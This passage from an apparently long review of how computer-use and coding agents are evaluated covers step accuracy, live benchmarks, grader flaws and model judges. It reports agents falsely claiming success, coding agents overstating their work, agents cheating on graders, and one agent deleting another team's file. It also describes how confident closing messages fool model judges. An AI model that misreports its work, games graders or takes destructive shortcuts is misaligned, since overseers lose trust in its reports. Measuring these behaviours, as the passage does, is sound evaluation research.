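For the same row, the compounding formula gives much too low a success rate. With a person locating the elements, SeeAct got about 63% of steps right, and tasks in these test sets average about seven actions. If errors were independent, around 4% of tasks would succeed. The share that matched the recording at every step was higher, at 13.3%, mainly because errors cluster. The live success rate was 51.1%, and Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these two figures to tasks that can be done in more than one way. *UItron* (2025) also reports that the same model consistently scores higher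 live than offline, and attributes this to the agent's freedom to explore and recover from errors.

### Step accuracy and success on a phone

Those comparisons concern whole tasks. Step accuracy is usually far above live success, and the size of the gap varies between models. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, collected scores for phone agents on ScreenSpot-V2, a grounding test, AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone sessions, and AndroidWorld, a live benchmark. These are six of the models:

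| Model | Grounding (ScreenSpot-V2) | Step accuracy (AndroidControl) | Tasks completed (AndroidWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 84.1% | 29.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0% | 52.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on recorded steps | 88.4% | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | not given | 69.2% | 16.4% |
| UI-S1-7B | 90.1% | 68.2% | 34.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 91.6% | 72.5% | 33.0% |

AgentCPM-GUI and UI-S1 had nearly the same step accuracy, but UI-S1 completed twice as many live tasks. Grounding was even less informative. UI-S1 is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training raised its grounding score by 1.1 points and its AndroidWorld score by 19. (The base model scored 22.0% on AndroidWorld in another listed result, so the real gain may be closer to 12 points.)

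Lu and colleagues measured the relationship with R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to another score accounts for. The R² with AndroidWorld success was 0.47 for step accuracy on AndroidControl and 0.40 for step accuracy on GUI Odyssey, another set of recordings. Step accuracy therefore weakly predicts which phone agent will finish more tasks.

They also proposed a better offline measure, called Semi-Online Performance. The model sees its own earlier outputs in its history instead of the person's, and the run ends at the first action that doesn't match the recording. If sᵢ is the number of successful steps in task i and tᵢ is the length of the recording, then over N tasks

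progress = (1/N) Σ sᵢ/tᵢ

and task success is the share of tasks with sᵢ = tᵢ. The final score is the average of the two, and it had an R² of 0.934 with AndroidWorld success.

That figure may not hold for other agents, because it comes from a small set of models and Lu and colleagues designed the measure alongside a training method that works in a similar way. A high R² also doesn't make the two percentages interchangeable. UI-S1-7B matched the whole recording in 16.3% of tasks but completed 34.0% of the tasks in AndroidWorld.

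*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* reports that, across six models, step accuracy correlated better with AndroidWorld success when the history included the model's own correct actions and reasoning. Six models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is, and the paper presents its method as an approximation of live testing rather than a substitute for it.

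Step accuracy is a particularly risky guide to task success when developers also train on it. Lu and colleagues trained the model in the third row of the table by rewarding the base model for matching recorded actions one at a time. Its step accuracy rose by 6.3 points, but its AndroidWorld score rose by only 0.8 points, which is one task out of 116. In one AndroidWorld task, the model had to read a receipt in a picture app and copy the transactions into a text file in another app. The trained model planned to move to the next app but then ended the run.

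A single late mistake can also make a task fail after a long run of correct actions. In another task, the agent has to press a button five times, remember the number that appears each time and enter the product of the five numbers in a form. UI-S1-7B remembered the numbers but at step 11 calculated 9 × 10 × 9 × 5 × 5 as 2,250 instead of 20,250.

### Recordings that accept more than one action

Step accuracy can be more useful when the evaluator accepts alternative actions. *OpenCUA* (2025) presents AgentNetBench, an offline benchmark of 100 computer tasks that allows several actions at a step. Its step scores correlated clearly with success on live tasks for agents limited to 15 steps, following a power law. The compounding formula pⁿ is also a power law, so it may have roughly the right shape even when the exponent isn't the number of steps. According to *OpenCUA*, the two scores should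 agree mainly when the step limit is low, because the agent has little chance to recover from errors.

*ElderBench* (2026) records several people doing the same phone task and merges their routes into a graph, in which each node is a screen and each link is an action. The agent passes if its actions lead to the final node and it then declares that it has finished. It can take any recorded route, but it fails if it takes an unrecorded one, even if that route would have worked on a real phone.

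### Retesting agents on the live web

Recordings of websites also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks about two years after the dataset appeared and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. They built a live version, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had at least two people judge every run.

OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents, including SeeAct, which was more than a year old by then, completed between 28% and 31%. These results were much lower than the roughly 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. WebVoyager also ran agents live, but its tasks were easier because many had shortcuts. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result completed 51% of a sample of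 them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

The six agents' average success rate was 31.6 points lower on tasks that took a person six to ten steps than on tasks that took up to five, and it fell another 15.4 points on longer tasks. The compounding formula predicts a decline, but longer tasks may also be harder at each step.

Operator, the best agent, took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it completed, partly because it kept rechecking the requirements and correcting its filters. A recording has no matching actions for most of these extra steps. Recordings may also lack obstacles that live agents meet. For example, Deng and colleagues removed the steps that closed pop-up windows from Mind2Web's recordings, but Xue and colleagues list unexpected pop-ups as a main reason that failed runs took so many steps.

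More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters or sorting. It often overlooked a number or date in the request, or applied the wrong range. An agent can make this mistake while clicking only real, working controls. Some runs failed because of a single missing click, when the agent filled in a form but never pressed "Submit".

Later models did not bring a large improvement at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 further evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, covering 12 models and two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 with SeeAct. By December 2026 the situation had changed considerably. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes other public browser benchmarks as nearly saturated for frontier models.

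### What OSWorld and AndroidWorld check

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, which run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. *UI-Mem* (2026) explains that the score comes directly from the state of the system. For example, one task is to delete three named recipes from a recipe app. Checking the app's data can confirm the deletion, whichever buttons the agent pressed. The benchmark also varies the details of its tasks, so an agent can't rely on one memorised sequence.

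Checks like these take work to build and maintain. *GUI-Shepherd* couldn't run the original AndroidWorld software on company computers, so it rewrote the code that reads the phone's state and all the rules that decide success. It tested the new version on every task and confirmed that a known model's score, 32.8%, was consistent with an outside reproduction.

OSWorld applies the same principle to 369 desktop tasks. In August 2026, 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, reported that an agent from the Chinese company Shizai Intelligence led the leaderboard with 90.2%. The best result that month on the newer OSWorld 2.0 was 73%, by an agent called Sai, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57%, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*. For AndroidWorld, the highest score in *UI-Mem*'s comparison from February 2026 is 71.1%, but that comparison consists largely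 of small open models, so it doesn't indicate the limit for agents in late 2026.

At 90%, the remaining failures can include a sizeable share of false fails, like the one caused by an OSWorld script that searched for a label the website had removed. Even an accurate final check reveals little about why an agent failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) therefore divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges to decide which ones an agent achieved. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

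The score for partial progress is lower than the success rate. If every successful run had to achieve every subgoal, the average share of subgoals achieved on a set of tasks could not be below the success rate on those tasks. The score may be lower because the two benchmarks contain different tasks, the judges miss some subgoals, or agents finish tasks by routes that skip the listed subgoals. In the last case, the partial-progress score would understate how often agents finished the task.

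### Finished according to the agent

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what failed runs look like from the agent's side. Its benchmark, ParaGUIBench, has 233 long tasks involving web searches, online shopping and office files. In the main system tested, GPT-5.4 acts as a planner and divides each task among up to five worker agents running the model Seed-1.8. Each worker has its own desktop and sends the planner a written report but no screenshots.

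The grader checks what the system leaves behind: spreadsheet cells, document formatting or the contents of a shopping cart. Visiting a web page leaves little to check, so Yu and colleagues rewrote tasks such as "reach this page" as "bookmark this page", and the grader reads the browser's bookmark file. For tasks that require an answer, the grader compares the text and allows for differences in wording. A run passes only if it produces everything the task requires and nothing extra.

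The system completed 108 of 233 tasks (46.4%). In 111 of the 125 failures, it wrongly reported success. In the other 14, it openly gave up or ran out of steps. If it also reported success on all 108 completed tasks, it claimed to have finished 219 tasks (94%), and about half of those claims were false.

Yu and colleagues read through the 111 runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Runs |
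|---|---|
| A worker carried out its part incorrectly | 59 |
| The planner divided the task badly | 20 |
| A worker claimed success without solving its part | 19 |
| The planner combined correct results into a wrong answer | 13 |

Besides wrong clicks, the largest group includes misread values and searches so literal that the worker reported an existing item as missing. In one spreadsheet task, a worker tried to select some cells by dragging but moved them instead. It noticed the mistake and recovered. All four workers later reported success and the planner answered "Done", but the saved files failed the check.

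False reports may be more common here than in a single agent that can see the screen, because the planner receives no screenshots. But Seed-1.8 had a similar problem when it worked alone. It averaged 36.6 steps on the tasks it failed, compared with 80.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of its early stops were confident wrong answers.

Newer agents make far fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be just as hard to notice. Artificial Analysis tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Several of the top agents, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to browser actions. Most of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway.

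## Can an agent's own report of success serve as a measure?

Most agents finish by reporting what they did. These reports are often wrong when the work has failed. In ParaGUIBench, for example, the system reported success in 111 of its 125 failures. Some evaluations still use these reports because they are easy to collect and require no access to the system the agent worked on.

An agent's judgment that it has finished usually decides when the run ends. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, give an example from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the measured speed was only 27.5 Mbps when the agent called the function that declares the task done, and the software stopped the run. A grader that checks the connection would still correctly score this run as a failure. The score becomes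 unreliable when the agent's report counts as evidence, either because the evaluator treats submitted work as completed work or because a model judge accepts the agent's closing message as true.

### Submitting a patch and fixing the bug

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared how often coding agents submit a patch with how often the patch works. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, using the same simple scaffold. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of submitted patches that passed the tests.

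| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that passed the tests | Submitted patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

Submission is a nested proxy, since a run without a patch can't fix the bug, but a very weak one. It ranks GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Mehta describes Gemini's missing patches as honest failures, which is generous in some cases. On one task, Gemini repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it reached the 250-step limit.

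Repeating the runs doesn't expose the problem either. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch all five times and every patch failed. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure and finds that the wrong patches for a task closely resemble each other, as if the model misread the issue the same way each time. But unfair tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, could produce the same pattern, so some of GPT-5's 19 silent failures may be reasonable fixes.

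Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for ten tasks whose code already contained the correct fix. Each model edited the code anyway in 60% to 90% of its runs. A submission rate would count these unnecessary edits as completed work.

Mehta accepts that leaderboards for coding agents report test results rather than submission rates, but argues that companies running agents in production rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix, so they watch whether runs finish and produce a patch.

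### What agents report after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents claim when they fail. It defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed the task and the actual state of the system.

The larger of Advani's two data sets has 9,876 τ²-bench runs by models from eight families. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's own checks. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully", and phrases that admit failure, such as "unable to process". The search labelled 616 of the runs false successes (36%) and 753 honest failures (44%). The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

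False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks, about 47% in the shop tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem is fixed, which might discourage false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking.

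All of these are shares of failures, and most of the runs succeeded. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. Counting claims would then have given a success rate of 89% instead of the true 82%. Self-reports can therefore give a nearly correct success rate for agents that seldom fail, while hiding a large share of their failures.

The second data set comes from AppWorld, where an agent ends a run by recording a status of success or failure. Advani used published runs from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Two of the four scaffolds recorded success every time they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without recording a status. Among failed runs that recorded a status in the other two scaffolds, 1,425 of 1,879 (75.8%) recorded success.

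Someone deciding whether to believe an agent needs to know what share of its success reports are false. According to the paper's counts, 71% of the 2,014 success reports from agents in those two scaffolds were false, compared with roughly 7% on τ²-bench. Much of the difference comes from how often the agents succeeded. Only 24% of the AppWorld runs with a recorded status had succeeded, and an agent that fails more often has more opportunities to report success falsely.

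Agents can also fail to report work they have finished. In the τ²-bench study of progress reports, Wang and colleagues told agents to end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task and compared the tags with the state of the simulated system. GPT-6 Astra's tags were correct at every point in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time once the task was complete. It often named an earlier stage instead, possibly because it was waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. These figures ignore a formatting error in its replies. A score based on its tags would count many successes as failures, so self-reports aren't reliable even as an upper limit on success.

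### Why model judges believe false reports

Advani tested whether model judges that read the whole run can detect false claims of success. Five models judged about 300 τ²-bench runs, using several prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. They were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt.

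Advani concludes that the judges take confident language as evidence of completion. They rated runs with confident closing messages as much more complete than runs that admitted failure, even though both kinds had failed. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of runs that had admitted failure, so that the messages claimed success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

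Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, though. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 on complete transcripts and only 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message. Giving it the task's full specification, including the expected actions, left it at 0.63. The judges apparently had trouble telling from the record of tool calls whether the agent had done the right thing, which makes a confident summary easy to rely on.

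### A detector based on API calls

Advani's alternative is a small statistical classifier that costs far less to run than a model judge. For AppWorld, its only input is the names of the API calls, in order. Runs in which the agent repeatedly looks things up without changing anything, and then finishes, tend to be false successes. Runs with several attempts to place the same order tend to be honest failures. The classifier's AUROC was 0.95 on held-out tasks and 0.86 on held-out models.

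These results are less useful than they look because the AppWorld data contain only failed runs. The classifier therefore separates failures the agent reported as successes from failures it reported honestly, which the agent's recorded status already does perfectly. A company monitoring its agents needs to separate false successes from real ones, and the AppWorld experiment doesn't test that.

A similar classifier for τ²-bench attempts this, using the words of the closing message instead of API calls. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks, but fell to 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simpler version back to around 0.8. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared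 with 13% for the best judge, but half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. Advani therefore recommends using the classifier to choose which runs to check, not as an automatic grader.

### Work reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks show whether an agent's claim of success matches the outcome, but a coding agent's report contains many smaller claims about edits, tests and deployments. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent did. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent described its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, while the overall rate of episodes fell.

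Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of these annotations. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the session's record of edits, commands and results, and two of the researchers independently assigned it to one or more categories. The records were good enough to classify 339 claims.

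Of those 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation, and a few fell into more than one category. The 69.3% is a share of claims that users had disputed and agents had conceded, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports overstate success. It may also exaggerate how common overstatement is among reporting errors, because a user is more likely to notice a missing feature than a miscounted file.

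In one case, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and its server code, ran a build that passed, and reported, "All changes are in place." But the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text boxes, so the agent had completed only part of the request. In another case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository, and reported "Done".

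To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). A report can describe successful work and still contain an error, such as a wrong count of files, so this rate does not measure how often the tasks failed. All the sessions come from developers who agreed to share logs from public projects, so the rate may differ inside companies.

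### How well judges agree with people

Many agent benchmarks use models as judges, so several groups have compared these judges with people. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by experts. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. Two experts who labelled the same subset of runs agreed 89.3% of the time.

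Some of the judges' mistakes came directly from the agent's account. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Such mistakes can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena tasks, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing the order.

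Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured both kinds of judging error on two sets of human-labelled web runs. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge, from the Online-Mind2Web paper, reads the actions and selected screenshots but not the final answer. The paper's own Universal Verifier reads all three. It writes a list of requirements from the task, finds the screenshots most relevant to each one, and relies on the screenshots when they conflict with the agent's account. Each cell gives the result for the 140-run set, then the 106-run set.

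| Judge and model | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

When both ran on GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge had similar false-pass rates, although only one read the agent's answer. Hiding the answer from the judge therefore seems to matter less than using a strong model and checking the answer against the screenshots. The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

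An agent's score can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. On the WebVoyager tasks, a GPT-5 agent scored 90.6% with WebVoyager's judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. The lower score isn't necessarily the true one, because the Universal Verifier also rejects some successful runs. In the table, which uses runs from a smaller agent, Fara-7B, it rejects 31% of successes. At that rate it could pass at most 69% of GPT-5's runs, even if every run succeeded, but it passed 71.0%, so the table's error rates can't apply to GPT-5 on these tasks. Correcting a score for a judge's errors requires a hand-graded sample from the same agent on the same tasks.

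*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. This doesn't show that the best judge is better than a person, because the judges were scored against final labels that the annotators settled by discussion, whereas the human figure compares individual opinions before discussion.

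The models made different kinds of mistakes on runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. Judges using GPT-5-mini marked a successful run as failed in 30 of 48 cases, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed something the agent had finished earlier. Judges using Qwen2.5-VL marked a failed run as successful in 71 of 78 cases, typically because they overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted partly finished work.

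### Questions that suit a model judge

To decide whether an agent succeeded, a judge must determine what the user wanted, what changed, and whether the changes meet the request. A program is usually more reliable than a judge at determining what changed. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares a model judge with a program that reads the application's state, using the same checklist on 120 computer tasks. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, where the program agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

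Judges do better when they can inspect the result. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored the files, databases or desktop as the agent had left them and gave the judge tools to examine them. For search tasks, it let the judge look up facts. This raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes they recognise, by an average of 0.13. It reached only 0.72, so access to the final state wasn't enough to make the judges dependable.

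Programs are poor at judging what an answer means. Lù and colleagues describe a WebArena task in which the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the program marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the park's name. A model judge can easily decide whether the sentence gives the right answer. ThinkingBox uses its judge only for narrow questions of this kind.

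When a task needs a broader judgment, the evaluator can still narrow what has to be judged. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) receives written completion criteria and a list of every difference between the final database and the expected one. It decides whether each difference breaks a criterion, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what happened from the conversation.

The same approach helps with checking agents' reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to split a coding agent's report into separate claims and compare each with the record of the work, looking for the kinds of error they had found in the disputed reports. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers who designed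 the detector also produced the human labels, which probably raises its score. The detector can also be too strict. It rejected one agent's claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

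## How do end-to-end scores go wrong?

A grader that checks the final state doesn't rely on the agent's report, but it can still pass a run in which the agent did nothing useful, or fail one in which the agent finished the job. Sometimes the benchmark's software never calls the grader.

### An agent that passes by doing nothing

An agent can pass τ-bench's refusal tasks, such as the earlier request to change a non-refundable ticket, just by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that stops immediately without reading the request. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent running GPT-4o had scored about 35%.

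GPT-4o was presumably still the more useful agent, since it could also handle requests that require a change to the records. But its total was below 38%, so it must sometimes have failed tasks that the idle agent passed, which an agent can only do by changing a record that should have stayed the same. Refusal tasks therefore do test restraint, but an agent that never reads anything gets the same credit as one that reads the policy and refuses.

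The idle agent looks even better on reliability. For most agents, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) falls as k rises. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks stays at 38% however large k is. Another trivial agent, which outputs the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. It also passed some tasks in which the grader searches the agent's messages for a piece of text.

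Zhu and colleagues present the idle agent's pass as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without the ability that the task is supposed to measure. But their item-by-item scores give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct points for outcome validity, which requires a pass to indicate a completed task. Either label is defensible, because the task can be read in two ways. If the agent is supposed to leave the ticket alone, the grader is right and the task is too easy. If it is supposed to tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed, the idle agent didn't do the task and the pass is false.

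### Flaws in ten benchmarks, and which ones remain

The idle agent was part of a wider audit in 2025. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist of good practice. Seven had problems with outcome validity, seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results. The effect on scores varied widely:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
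|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | An agent could overwrite the tests | A cheating agent could score 100% |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The random test inputs missed many errors | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks only | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

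KernelBench shows how a test can run a program without revealing whether it is correct. One function in the benchmark returns zero for any input below 2. If all the random inputs are below 2, a program that always returns zero passes.

The SWE-Lancer figure is the score a cheating agent could get, not a measured error in published results. The OSWorld figure covers only the 46 Chrome tasks, 13 of which no longer worked. Those 13 can lower the score on all 369 OSWorld tasks by at most 3.5 percentage points.

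Developers have fixed some of the flaws. Zhu and colleagues helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause and learns from the delay. The grader had counted this attack as a success if the pause command appeared in the database log, but the command can appear there without running. This mistake had raised the success rate by 32.5 points.

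OSWorld has also had a major update that affected most of its task instructions, according to the research group Epoch AI. About 10% of its tasks still rely on live data, so a change to a website can break them.

Liu (2026) reports in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the version of τ-bench behind one public leaderboard still counts an unchanged database as a pass on tasks that require only lookups. Release 1.0.0 of its successor, τ²-bench, changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu measured how this change affected the scores of real agents but didn't test an agent that does nothing.

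Some newer benchmarks, including ThinkingBox, are checked for these problems before release. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to its own tasks and identifies the lack of a human baseline as its main remaining gap.

### Exploitable graders and agents that cheat

Other benchmarks have flaws similar to SWE-Lancer's. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley built an agent to exploit the software that runs and grades eight well-known benchmarks. The agent got very high scores without solving any tasks.

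A benchmark can also reward memorised actions, even if its grader works perfectly. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a small script that repeats a recorded sequence of actions without reading the screen. The script outperformed frontier models on prominent computer-use benchmarks whose tasks never vary.

To see why, suppose that an agent attempts each task k times and the script keeps a successful recording whenever there is one. If the computer always responds in the same way, the recording will work every time. The script's success rate is then the source agent's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task that the agent completes half the time, pass@1 is 50% but pass@5 is

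1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The final state is correct in these runs, so a stricter grader wouldn't help. The benchmark has to vary its tasks.

An agent built to exploit graders shows that cheating is possible, but not how often ordinary agents cheat. To measure that, the security start-up Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these runs, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed this run.

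GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan designed these scenarios to measure cheating, so it would be wrong to subtract 62.8 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on another benchmark. The differences between models are more informative, because the earlier comparison of two agents assumed that a grader wrongly passes the same share of each agent's failures. If one model often takes a loophole and another almost never does, a benchmark with an exploitable grader will favour the first. Cheating also happens in tests meant to measure ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour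 in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

### Failures that were not the agent's fault

Graders also mark successful runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models judged every run from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

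The benchmarks were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these (10.7%), the agent had done the task and the grader rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task itself was broken.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Agent really failed | Grader error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
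| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected the answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task involving the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery data.

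OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, yet ten of its 57 recorded failures were wrong. WorkArena, which checks records in a business system, had no detected errors in 24 runs. That fits the earlier evidence that programs read records well, but the sample is too small to be sure. If 10% of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time.

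The overall rate of 15.3% is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and that range doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as success. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers judged, one model judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2% wrong. The rate also depends on the evidence reviewers have. Without the screenshots, one model found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

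### Why auditing failures isn't enough

Dong, Ma and colleagues found that about one in ten recorded failures in computer-use evaluations was really a success. This doesn't establish that the scores are too low overall, because they sampled only failures and so couldn't measure how many recorded passes were false.

Let q be the reported success rate, f the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and g the share of recorded passes that were really failures. The true success rate is then

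s = q(1 − g) + (1 − q)f

so the score is too low by

s − q = (1 − q)f − qg

An audit of failures estimates f. Without g, even the sign of the difference is unknown. (These are shares of the grader's verdicts, unlike the rates a and b used earlier, which are shares of the true failures and successes.)

Auditing only the failed runs can't show whether a benchmark's reported success rate is too low or too high. Suppose a benchmark reports 60 passes in 100 runs, and an audit finds that four of the 40 failures were really successes. The true success rate is 64% if all 60 passes are genuine, still 60% if four of them are false, and 52% if 12 are false.

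False passes matter more as the reported score rises. At a reported score of 90%, the same audit result would add only one success per 100 runs, so two false passes among the 90 would make that score too high. At 20%, it would add eight successes, so eight of the 20 passes would have to be false to cancel them out.

No agent could have finished the broken tasks, so counting them as successes would be wrong. Removing them from the total is fairer. For the 150 audited runs, only the 10.7% belongs in f.

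### Runs that never reached the grader

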